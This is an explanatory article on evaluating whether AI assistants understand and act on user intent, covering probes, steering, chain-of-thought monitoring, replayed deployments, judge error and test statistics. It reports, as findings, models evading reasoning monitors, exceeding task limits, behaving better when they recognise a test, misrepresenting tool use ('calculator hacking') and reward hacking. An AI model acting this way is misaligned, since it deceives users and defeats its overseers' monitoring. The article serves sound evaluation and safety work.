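If an assistant pays the wrong Acme invoice, the payment log records the mistake but not its cause. The model may have misunderstood which invoice the owner meant, or it may have understood correctly and then failed to act on that understanding. Researchers who can inspect a model's internal calculations can sometimes tell which happened.

### How a linear probe works

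A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every piece of the text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from those numbers. It computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b*, until *p* is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the rest.

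Friedman and Duede describe a probe for truth. Researchers run sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" through a model and give the probe only the resulting activations and a "true" or "false" label for each. If the probe then labels new activations correctly, the activations must contain something that separates true sentences from false ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that researchers keep probes simple so that the probes read what the activations encode instead of learning the task themselves.

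A tester could train a probe on payment requests labelled "means the smaller invoice" or "means the larger". But if owners who mean the smaller one tend to write "today's invoice", the probe could succeed just by detecting the word "today's", and a convincing study has to rule that out.

### A wish for praise or for criticism

Kwon designed an experiment with this problem in mind. In each message, someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions differ only in the words before the same ending ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."). In one, the sender is proud and doesn't usually share their work, while in the other, the sender asks for blunt comments before publishing.

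There were 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each wish. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't rely on wording it had seen before. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48 on the same test, where guessing would score 0.50. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 36 layers, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, the probe scored 1.00 even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main test therefore suggests that the model computes something about the sender's wish as it processes the message.

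The probe also reached 1.00 on five other models. In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference, but said, for example, that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going in their portfolio. Probes scored 0.87 to 0.95, though a classifier using only word counts reached 0.65. Mentioning a birthday present also makes a message warmer, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.83. That is still better than guessing, but the evidence is less clear for this version, which is closer to how people really write.

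### Changing the activations

Although the probe could read the wish perfectly, Qwen2.5-3B's replies often ignored it. When the sender wanted recognition, only 65% of replies gave it without offering unrequested feedback. Kwon then tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes its reply:

new activations = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the direction, which Kwon took from the weights of a probe at layer 30, and α sets the strength. At half strength, 82% of replies respected the wish, and at full strength 98% did. Stronger steering made the replies incoherent. Three people, including Kwon, also judged a sample of replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By their majority verdicts, the share of replies that respected the wish rose similarly, from 71% to 100%.

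| Model | Respects the wish by default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Kwon counts the first three models as showing the failure. The other three had little room to improve.

Steering had a serious side effect. When Kwon applied it to messages whose senders had asked for criticism, the share of replies that gave any fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% on the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. A firm that steered its assistant this way would fix one misunderstanding but make the assistant withhold criticism more often from users who asked for it.

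It's also unclear how specific the effect is to the learned direction. Kwon compared it with 48 random directions of the same size, measuring how much each changed the number of replies with feedback in a set of 24 messages. On the two smaller Qwen models, the learned direction changed that number by 14 and 16, while the strongest random directions changed it by 13 and 15. For a different pair of wishes, wanting to be listened to versus wanting help, probes could still read the wish (0.71 to 0.86), but random directions changed the replies as much as the learned one did.

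Kwon also tried to explain why only some models fail, and specified the test before running it. Kwon predicted that in models that respect the wish by default, the intent direction would line up more closely with the direction that favours opening a reply with praise rather than feedback. The result was inconclusive. Of the six models, Phi-3.5-mini respected the wish most often, but its two directions lined up least.

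Kwon worked alone with constructed messages and small models, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The probe results are the strongest part of the experiment because the identical endings and held-out phrasings rule out the most obvious alternative explanation.

### Inferring the intent and acting on it

A misunderstanding can arise when the model infers what the user wants or when it acts on that inference, and the two problems need different remedies. If the accounts assistant never worked out that the owner meant the smaller invoice, it needs more information, such as a complete ledger search or an answer from the owner. If it did work this out but still prepared the larger payment, another question would mostly waste the owner's time. A clearer instruction, further training or a check in the harness is more likely to help.

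Kwon's results with prompts suggest that the wording of such an instruction matters a great deal. Stating explicitly what the sender wanted raised Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 93%, almost as high as steering. Telling it only to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%. An operator who adds "think about what the user really wants" to a system prompt should measure the effect before relying on it.

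### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can read information that the model never uses. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about linear probes in general, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) demonstrates it. In the second paper, the researchers could read a count from the models' activations with a linear formula, but changing that count by large amounts almost never changed the models' answers. Copying all the last-layer activations from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer in all 20 trials per model, but copying only the readable count never did.

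Steering is better evidence than probing that the model uses the information, because steering changes the behaviour. But on Qwen2.5-3B, steering had almost no effect at layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, and worked only from about layer 28. Kwon interprets this as the model representing the wish before using it, but cautions that the same pattern is common for information that models do act on.

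Philosophers ask for more than a successful probe before they call an internal state a belief. Friedman and Duede set out four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024. Applied to the belief that the owner means the smaller invoice, they would require roughly the following:

- *Accuracy*: states of this kind are usually true, so they normally match the invoice the owner has in mind.
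- *Coherence*: the state fits with the model's other states, for example one about the amount it is going to pay.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state appears in other settings, such as emails and requests about other suppliers.
- *Use*: the state typically helps determine which invoice the assistant pays.

High probe scores are mainly evidence of accuracy, and also of uniformity if they hold up on new kinds of messages. Steering tests use. Even if a state met all four conditions, the model might merely treat it as good enough to act on, so Friedman and Duede want to watch how behaviour changes with the stakes. For example, a model might assume the user means the smaller invoice when the payment is routine, but not when it would empty the account.

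They also warn that a probe may track a different concept from the one its designers intended, such as "what experts believe" instead of "what is true". A probe for intent could similarly detect what people who write in a certain way usually want, which would fail for an unusual owner.

### Probes for ambiguity and false premises

Even a signal that a request is unclear would help an accounts assistant. Zhang, Duan and colleagues trained probes to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones in three open models, with 91% to 97% accuracy (*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, 2025). *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports a similar separation for medical questions.

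In Zhang and colleagues' data, the clear questions were versions of the ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as a country or a year, so the probe may have partly detected longer or more specific wording. The researchers compared the probe with other ways of detecting ambiguity, but not with a simple word counter like Kwon's.

They also steered the models on ambiguous questions they had previously answered directly. Changing just one to three values per layer state made the models refuse or ask for clarification in 12% to 52% of cases, and changing all the values at that layer raised this to between 54% and 93%. For payments, the difference between refusing and asking would matter, because a refusal doesn't help the owner pay Acme.

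"The Acme invoice" also contains a false premise, that there is only one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether probes can detect questions that should not get a direct answer. Each score below is the chance that a method, given one random question that should get a direct answer and one that should not, correctly tells which is which, so 0.5 is guessing. On a standard set of answerable and unanswerable questions, probes on five small models scored 0.97 to 0.99. But word counts alone scored 0.87, because the two kinds of question came from different sources.

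The same type of probe scored only 0.69 to 0.73 on real questions from Reddit, some of which had false premises. Word counts scored 0.59, and asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.43 to 0.67. The probe was still the best method, but it was far less reliable than in the first test.

Wagner then used a probe to decide when Llama-3.1-8B should check a premise. By default, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt included an instruction to point out false assumptions, the model challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions. When the instruction was included only if the probe detected a possible false premise, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. About a quarter of the questions in the full collection had false premises, so at those rates about half of the challenges would still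 be mistaken, compared with 70% if the model always received the instruction.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a related gap in the model Minerva-7B, which could correct a falsehood when asked about it but tended to accept it when the prompt assumed it was true. These studies support Kwon's distinction between what a model can work out and what it does by default. They aren't replications, because they concern properties of a question, not what its sender wants.

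### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a *chain of thought*, can include an explicit interpretation of the user's request, such as "The user probably means the overdue invoice." In March 2026, OpenAI described such reasoning as generally easy to monitor and useful for spotting behaviour that departs from the user's goals.

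The written reasoning may leave out what determined the action. In one of the tests OpenAI described in December 2025, the tester changes one thing in the agent's surroundings and checks whether the reason for any change in behaviour appears in the written reasoning. A tester could run the Acme request with the larger invoice overdue, then again with it not yet due. If the assistant switches invoices but the due date doesn't appear in its reasoning, the reasoning is an incomplete account of how it chose.

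This evidence has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that the monitoring findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. An ordinary payment request contains no such instruction, so these results don't show that Astra's reasoning about invoices is misleading.

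The trend may continue. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The paper relied on two indirect measures, both of which it calls imperfect: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's successor is better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

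Even candid reasoning doesn't guarantee the right action. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them, though it did so much less often when the instructions stated those limits explicitly. So the tester has good reason to stop a payment if the accounts assistant's reasoning names the wrong invoice, but still has to check the payment call if it names the right one.

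Written reasoning is the closest many firms can get to the model's internal process, because probing and steering require access to activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Astra. A firm could probe an open model instead, but it wouldn't learn much about the closed one. Kwon's six models all represented the sender's wish but differed widely in how often they acted on it.

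## Writing a testable hypothesis about a deployed assistant

Most firms can't examine a model's activations, so they have to judge an assistant by what it does. Suppose the company that sells the accounts assistant says "it respects what users want". A firm couldn't clearly refute that claim with any payment log. If the assistant paid the wrong invoice, the seller could reply that the request was vague, that the firm had changed a setting, or that one mistake proves nothing.

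### The parts of a hypothesis

A behavioural hypothesis rules out these replies by fixing five things before the test starts.

| Part | The Acme version |
|---|---|
| System | The firm's assistant as configured on 1 October, including the model version, system prompt, harness, tools and safeguards |
| Situations | Staff requests to pay a supplier when two of its open invoices fit the words and differ by at least 1,000 euros |
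| Behaviour | The assistant sends a payment before asking which invoice the user means |
| Threshold | This happens in fewer than 2% of such situations |
| Refuting result | 11 or more such payments in 300 randomly chosen situations |

If the true rate were 2%, a test of this size would produce 11 or more such payments only about 4% of the time. Zero or one would be good evidence for the claim. Two to ten would be inconclusive, so the firm should also agree in advance what to do in that case.

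The choice of situations can greatly change a measured failure rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report two figures for how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced hateful content that its rules forbid. The rate was 5.7% on prompts that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models handled them badly. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations it was 39 per 100,000 replies, almost 150 times lower. OpenAI warns in the model's system card that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

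The behaviour needs a rubric, a set of written rules for deciding whether it occurred. For Acme, the rubric has to settle some awkward cases:

- "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't count as asking, because it doesn't identify an invoice.
- "You mean the one for 1,200 euros?" counts, even though it mentions only one invoice.
- A payment scheduled for tomorrow counts as sent if nobody has to approve it.
- A refusal to pay isn't a failure under this hypothesis, but the tester records it separately.

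Testers won't think of all these cases in advance, so they should draft the rubric while reading trial runs, then exclude those runs from the real test.

The threshold should depend on what the firm can tolerate. At a threshold of 2%, if a firm has 1,000 such requests a year, the assistant would make 20 payments without asking a question. If it guesses wrongly in 15% of those, it pays the wrong invoice three times a year. A threshold of zero would be untestable, since no number of runs without a failure proves that failures never happen. Williams and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. They limited the claim to behaviours in at least 0.003% of replies, roughly the lowest rate they could reliably detect with a sample of 700,000, even assuming that their search would find anything that appeared ten times.

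### Where hypotheses come from

Complaints are the obvious source of hypotheses. If three employees report that the assistant paid an old invoice instead of a new one, the firm has a behaviour to define and some idea of the situations that produce it. The firm can't tell from complaints how often the mistake happens, because people complain only about mistakes they notice.

Incidents can also be a source of tests. After problems with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and turned the observed failures into new tests. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is encouraging, though this is the company's account of its own model.

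Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and a tester can treat each rule as a prediction. Two examples are the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. With an earlier update to the Model Spec, OpenAI released early results on how well its models followed the rules (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

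One rule in the February 2025 version of the Spec fits the Acme case closely. As *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists it, the model should "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The difficulty is "when appropriate", which no log can settle. A tester has to replace it with a condition, such as a gap of at least 1,000 euros between the invoices, and can take that condition from the comparison of expected losses. The rule then yields at least three hypotheses:

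- When the gap is large, the assistant rarely pays without asking.
- When only one invoice matches, it rarely asks.
- When it pays without asking, its reply nearly always says which invoice it assumed.

Developers revise these documents, so the hypothesis should quote the rule and give the version's date. A failure doesn't prove that the developer broke its promise, since the firm's own system prompt may have caused it.

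### Realism and control

After specifying which situations the hypothesis covers, the tester needs examples of them. One approach is to copy real use as closely as possible, with last quarter's requests, the real harness and a copy of the ledger. The measured failure rate should then be close to what staff will experience. But real requests differ in many ways at once, so if the assistant fails mostly on hurried messages about large invoices from old suppliers, the tester can't tell which of those three features causes the failures.

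Another approach is to build test situations and change one thing at a time. The tester could send "Pay the Acme invoice" a hundred times with the larger invoice overdue and a hundred times with it not yet due. This shows whether the due date affects the assistant's choice, but not how often the firm's staff will run into the problem, because the tester decided how often the larger invoice was overdue.

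For the 2% claim, the firm needs the realistic version. If the claim fails, the controlled version helps to find the cause.

Tests of longer conversations also need someone to play the user, usually another language model. Testing the Acme hypothesis mostly doesn't require this, because a run can end as soon as the assistant sends a payment or asks which invoice the user means. If the assistant first asks something else, such as whether the money should go out today, a fixed reply of "yes, today" lets the run continue without identifying the invoice. A simulated user who said more might mention the amount and make the test too easy.

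### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed the realistic approach furthest. The method that Williams and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each one.
2. Discard the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Have a judge, in this case GPT-5 Thinking with a rubric, mark whether the new reply contains each unwanted behaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
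4. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, such as lying about tool use. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, after removing identifying details.

The researchers then compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's difficult prompts, using the nine kinds of forbidden content that both methods cover. In 13 cases, a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither model had produced any forbidden content. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers analysed the others after those models' real rates were available.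 When small changes are included, replaying was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast from replayed conversations was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

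To find out what caused the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its original behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT, not from changes in what users asked. If the replay software had matched ChatGPT exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A firm that replays old payment requests should therefore first check whether its test harness matches the deployed system.

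Replaying an agent's work is harder because an untested model mustn't send real payments during the test. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, and asked a third model to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. With no extra help, the simulation passed as real 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the third model could only guess. The accounts assistant needs something similar, a ledger restored to its state when the owner typed the request.

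OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outsiders also lack the private conversations. Replaying public ones from WildChat instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the researchers correctly predicted, 64% of the time, which of two models would do better. OpenAI notes that WildChat still preserves much of the information about which failures are common and which are rare.

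### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of behavioural tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was in a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

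Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. They gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about who is checking its work and how.

| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
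|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures what a model can work out when asked, but most models in most tests are never asked. The other two columns are closer to the real concern, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down. On all three measures, though, replayed conversations are much closer to real ones than purpose-built tests are.

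Most tests seem to be recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A dummy ledger could also be recognisable if its suppliers are called "Test Supplier A" and "Test Supplier B" and every invoice is for a round amount. The firm can check by mixing transcripts from its test with real ones and asking a model which are tests. If the model labels far more of the test transcripts than the real ones as tests, the ledger needs to be more realistic.

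### When the judge is wrong

Someone or something has to apply the rubric to each run. With hundreds of runs this is often a language model, and it will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and correctly clears 95% of good runs. If it flags 7% of runs, the true failure rate is not 7%. The flags include 90% of the failures plus 5% of the good runs, so

flagged share = 0.90 × failure rate + 0.05 × (1 − failure rate)

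Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flagged share + cleared share − 1) / (caught share + cleared share − 1) = (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 2.4%

Out of 1,000 runs, about 24 would be real failures. The judge would flag 21 of them, along with 49 good runs. If the assistant never failed, the judge would still flag 5% of runs, and a careless tester would reject the 2% hypothesis.

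The correction is only as good as the two accuracy figures it uses. If the judge clears 94% of good runs instead of 95%, the same 7% implies a failure rate of 1.2%, and if it clears 96%, the rate is 3.5%. A one-point error in that figure therefore decides whether the assistant passes, and estimating the figure to within one point would take roughly 1,800 hand-checked good runs.

It is usually easier to have a person check every flagged run. In this example, the person would read 70 transcripts and find about 21 real failures. Dividing by 0.90 to allow for the failures the judge missed gives about 24 again, and the share of good runs that the judge clears no longer matters. The Acme test needs less judging, because a program can use the payment log to find every run in which the assistant paid without sending a message first. The judge is needed only for runs with a message before the payment,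 to decide whether the message asked which invoice the user meant.

A judge's accuracy on one kind of transcript may not hold for another. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, had two language models mark answers about imaginary worlds with different laws of physics, and sent the answers to a person when the two disagreed too much. The judges' reliability in one world didn't carry over to the others. Models also reviewed their own work poorly, reporting no errors in at least two thirds of trials where their earlier steps contained one. Although physics puzzles differ greatly from invoices, the remedy for both is to check the judge on a sample of the transcripts it will mark.

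### Automated auditors

Some tools automate the whole test. In Petri, which is open source, an auditor model creates a scenario and simulates both the user and the target model's tools. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the result. Petri's developers originally designed it to find harmful behaviour, but it has since become part of a tool for measuring how often such behaviour occurs.

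In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) show how much those measurements can depend on the background material the auditor receives. They ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and background material. One behaviour they audited for was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Three judges scored each audit from 1 to 10.

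| Auditor → target | No extra material | With a real codebase | With transcripts of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 → Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 → DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The targets were the same in every column, yet Grok 4.5 looks either almost harmless or thoroughly dishonest depending on what the auditor had read. Most of the effect remained when the researchers supplied only the abstract of the paper behind the benchmark, with no transcripts, but the boost disappeared when they described reward hacking in different words. This suggests that the auditor wasn't mainly learning about the target's weaknesses from the transcripts.

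The fall with a codebase is harder to interpret. A real codebase may restrict the auditor to less tempting scenarios, or the target may cheat less when the work looks real. If the second explanation is right, the lower score is the more realistic one. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, giving in to pressure and following harmful instructions. The three judges agreed only moderately, and nobody compared their judgements with people's.

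An auditor's scores therefore describe the target only in the scenarios that auditor wrote from the material it was given. A tester who uses an auditor should try more than one beforehand, and should specify the chosen auditor, its instructions and its background material when defining the situations the hypothesis covers.

### Committing to the test in advance

With all these choices, a tester can get the answer they want, even without meaning to. Someone who hopes the assistant will pass can loosen the rubric after reading the failures, or try four judges and report only the one that gave the highest scores. *Preregistration* prevents this by having the tester publish a dated hypothesis, rubric and analysis plan before anyone sees the results.

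For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues preregistered the main hypothesis that replaying would beat assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The hypothesis failed because replaying, though more accurate for 11 of 20 behaviours, was no better on average. Replaying did do better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially. That result is useful, but without a preregistered main hypothesis, the paper could have reported it alone.

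Their second hypothesis was that replaying would give better forecasts than the difficult prompts. The *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if neither method were really better) was 0.006 at first, but rose to 0.047 after the researchers corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the forecasts from the difficult prompts. They had already seen the outcomes by then, so they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation. They had also improved the replay software after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the model's real rates.

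Preregistration is weaker for tests of language models, because a researcher can run a released model a hundred times in private and then "preregister" the version of the test that worked. A medical researcher can't do this with data that doesn't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose developing the test on current models, preregistering it with rules for which future models qualify, and running the deciding test on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

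The researchers tested the idea on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. One was to identify which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, when presumably none were. The other was to compare people's food diaries from two consecutive days, when calories were no lower on the second day on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and recorded which produced a false finding. The false finding disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered test on Grok 4.20, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

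The diary result is weaker than it looks. A false finding there meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time, and a model that guessed at random on 100 diaries would fall below that threshold about 69% of the time. The observed 73% is close to that, so many of the "findings" may have been luck and would also have disappeared with a fresh set of diaries. Still, a confirmatory test is partly meant to remove lucky results, and the wait for the next model was short. It would have averaged two weeks for a researcher who preregistered on a random day during the study.

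Changing the model would change the firm's system, so testing the next release can't settle a claim about the current one. The firm can instead fix its hypothesis and rubric today and test on next month's payment requests. Because those requests don't exist yet, this gives much the same protection as testing on an unreleased model. When the firm plans an upgrade, it can use the next-model version by writing down in advance what the new model must achieve before it may handle payments.

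Sometimes the test itself is broken. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe three such cases from their own research. In one, a program failed to reset its data between runs, so every method under test received the same score and no error message appeared. The Acme test could go wrong similarly. If the dummy ledger keeps the payment from the first run, the second run starts with only one open invoice, and an assistant that sensibly pays it will count as a failure.

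Chen and colleagues recommend leaving the original plan in place and adding a dated note of each repair. If the tester has already collected data, the note should include a check that others can use to see whether the earlier results still stand. Here the check is to count the open Acme invoices at the start of every run and discard any run that didn't begin with two.

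## Testing one hypothesis with a limited number of runs

Suppose the firm gives its assistant 100 requests that each fit two open Acme invoices, and the assistant asks which one to pay in all 100 runs. An assistant that pays without asking in 2% of such cases would still have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes in 100 runs. So 100 good runs aren't quite enough to support the claim that the assistant pays without asking less than 2% of the time. In the calculations that follow, a *failure* is a payment made without asking, and the tester marks every run correctly.

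### A test without failures

A *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test tries to rule out. The firm wants to show that the failure rate is below 2%, so its null hypothesis is that the rate is 2% or more. If the rate is exactly 2% and the runs are independent, the chance of a result at least as favourable as *n* runs without a failure is

*p*-value = 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>

A failure rate above 2% would make a clean test even less likely, so the firm only needs to check 2%. By convention, testers reject the null hypothesis when the *p*-value is below 5%. The *p*-value is 5.03% after 148 clean runs and 4.93% after 149, so the firm needs 149.

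The same calculation gives a *confidence bound*, here the highest failure rate that the data leave open at the 5% level. After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound *u* solves (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so

*u* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 149 runs, *u* is 1.99%. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *u*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *u* is small, ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u*, so *u* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. By this rule, a firm that wants a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs.

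The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If many firms ran tests of a fixed size, at most 5% would get a bound below their assistant's true rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies this bound to a detector of AI-written text, points out that the bound doesn't give the probability that a particular system's rate is low.

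A common shortcut for calculating a 95% confidence interval is to take the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error. When a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

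### When one run fails

If one of the 149 runs fails, the upper bound rises from 1.99% to 3.1% and the *p*-value from 5% to 20%, so the firm can no longer say it has supported the 2% claim.

One failure in 149 runs doesn't refute the claim either. The chance of exactly one failure is 34% if the true rate is 1%, but only 15% if it is 2%, so the result weakly favours the lower rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the same point about safety tests: where failures are common enough, seeing only one can be evidence for the lower of two failure rates.

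A test planned with 236 runs could allow one failure and still put the upper bound on the failure rate below 2%. But the tester can't start with 149 runs, see a failure and then add 87 more. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would pass that two-stage test 7.5% of the time, because it has two chances to pass. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a method that allows for checking the results repeatedly, such as those in the next section.

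### Power

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. For the Acme claim, it is the chance that an assistant with a failure rate below 2% will pass. The table compares three tests, each allowing as many failures as possible while keeping the upper bound below 2%.

| True failure rate | 149 runs, no failures | 300 runs, at most 1 | 1,000 runs, at most 12 |
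|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 22% | 20% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 96% | Over 99% |

The top row shows the chance of passing an assistant that shouldn't pass. The other rows show the test's power, which is the chance of passing an assistant that should. The 300-run test proposed earlier is a poor choice if the firm expects a rate of about 1%, because such an assistant would pass only a fifth of the time and the result would nearly always be inconclusive when it didn't.

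Comparing two versions of an assistant usually takes far more runs than showing that one version's failure rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each version. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce that number. In one example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), analysing the differences question by question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third.

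### Runs that are not independent

All these figures assume independent runs drawn from the situations the hypothesis covers, which testers rarely have. Writing ten requests and running each 30 times is much easier than collecting 300 different ones, but runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose the assistant handles 49 out of 50 wordings correctly, but on the other one it pays without asking half the time. Its overall failure rate is 1%, so the 2% claim is true. The tester picks ten wordings, including the bad one, and runs each 30 times. The tester sees 15 failures in 300 runs, a rate of 5%.

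If the tester treats the runs as independent, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the 95% interval is 2.5% to 7.5%. The 15 failures are well above the limit of 11 that the firm set for refuting the claim. If the true rate were 2%, 300 independent runs would produce 15 or more failures only about 0.1% of the time. The tester would announce that the claim is false only because one wording was an unlucky choice. Such tests would wrongly refute the claim about 17% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for independent runs.

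*Clustered* standard errors correct for this by treating each wording as a unit. For each wording, the tester adds up how far its runs lie above or below the overall average, then squares that total:

standard error = √(sum of the squared totals) / number of runs

The bad wording has 15 failures where the average would give 1.5, so its total is 13.5. Each of the others has a total of −1.5. The standard error is therefore √(13.5² + 9 × 1.5²) / 300, or 4.7 points, and the interval stretches from zero to about 14%. That easily includes 2%. (The assistant does have a real problem with the bad wording, and the firm should fix it. The test just can't show how common such wordings are.)

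Another way to express the loss is the effective number of runs:

effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

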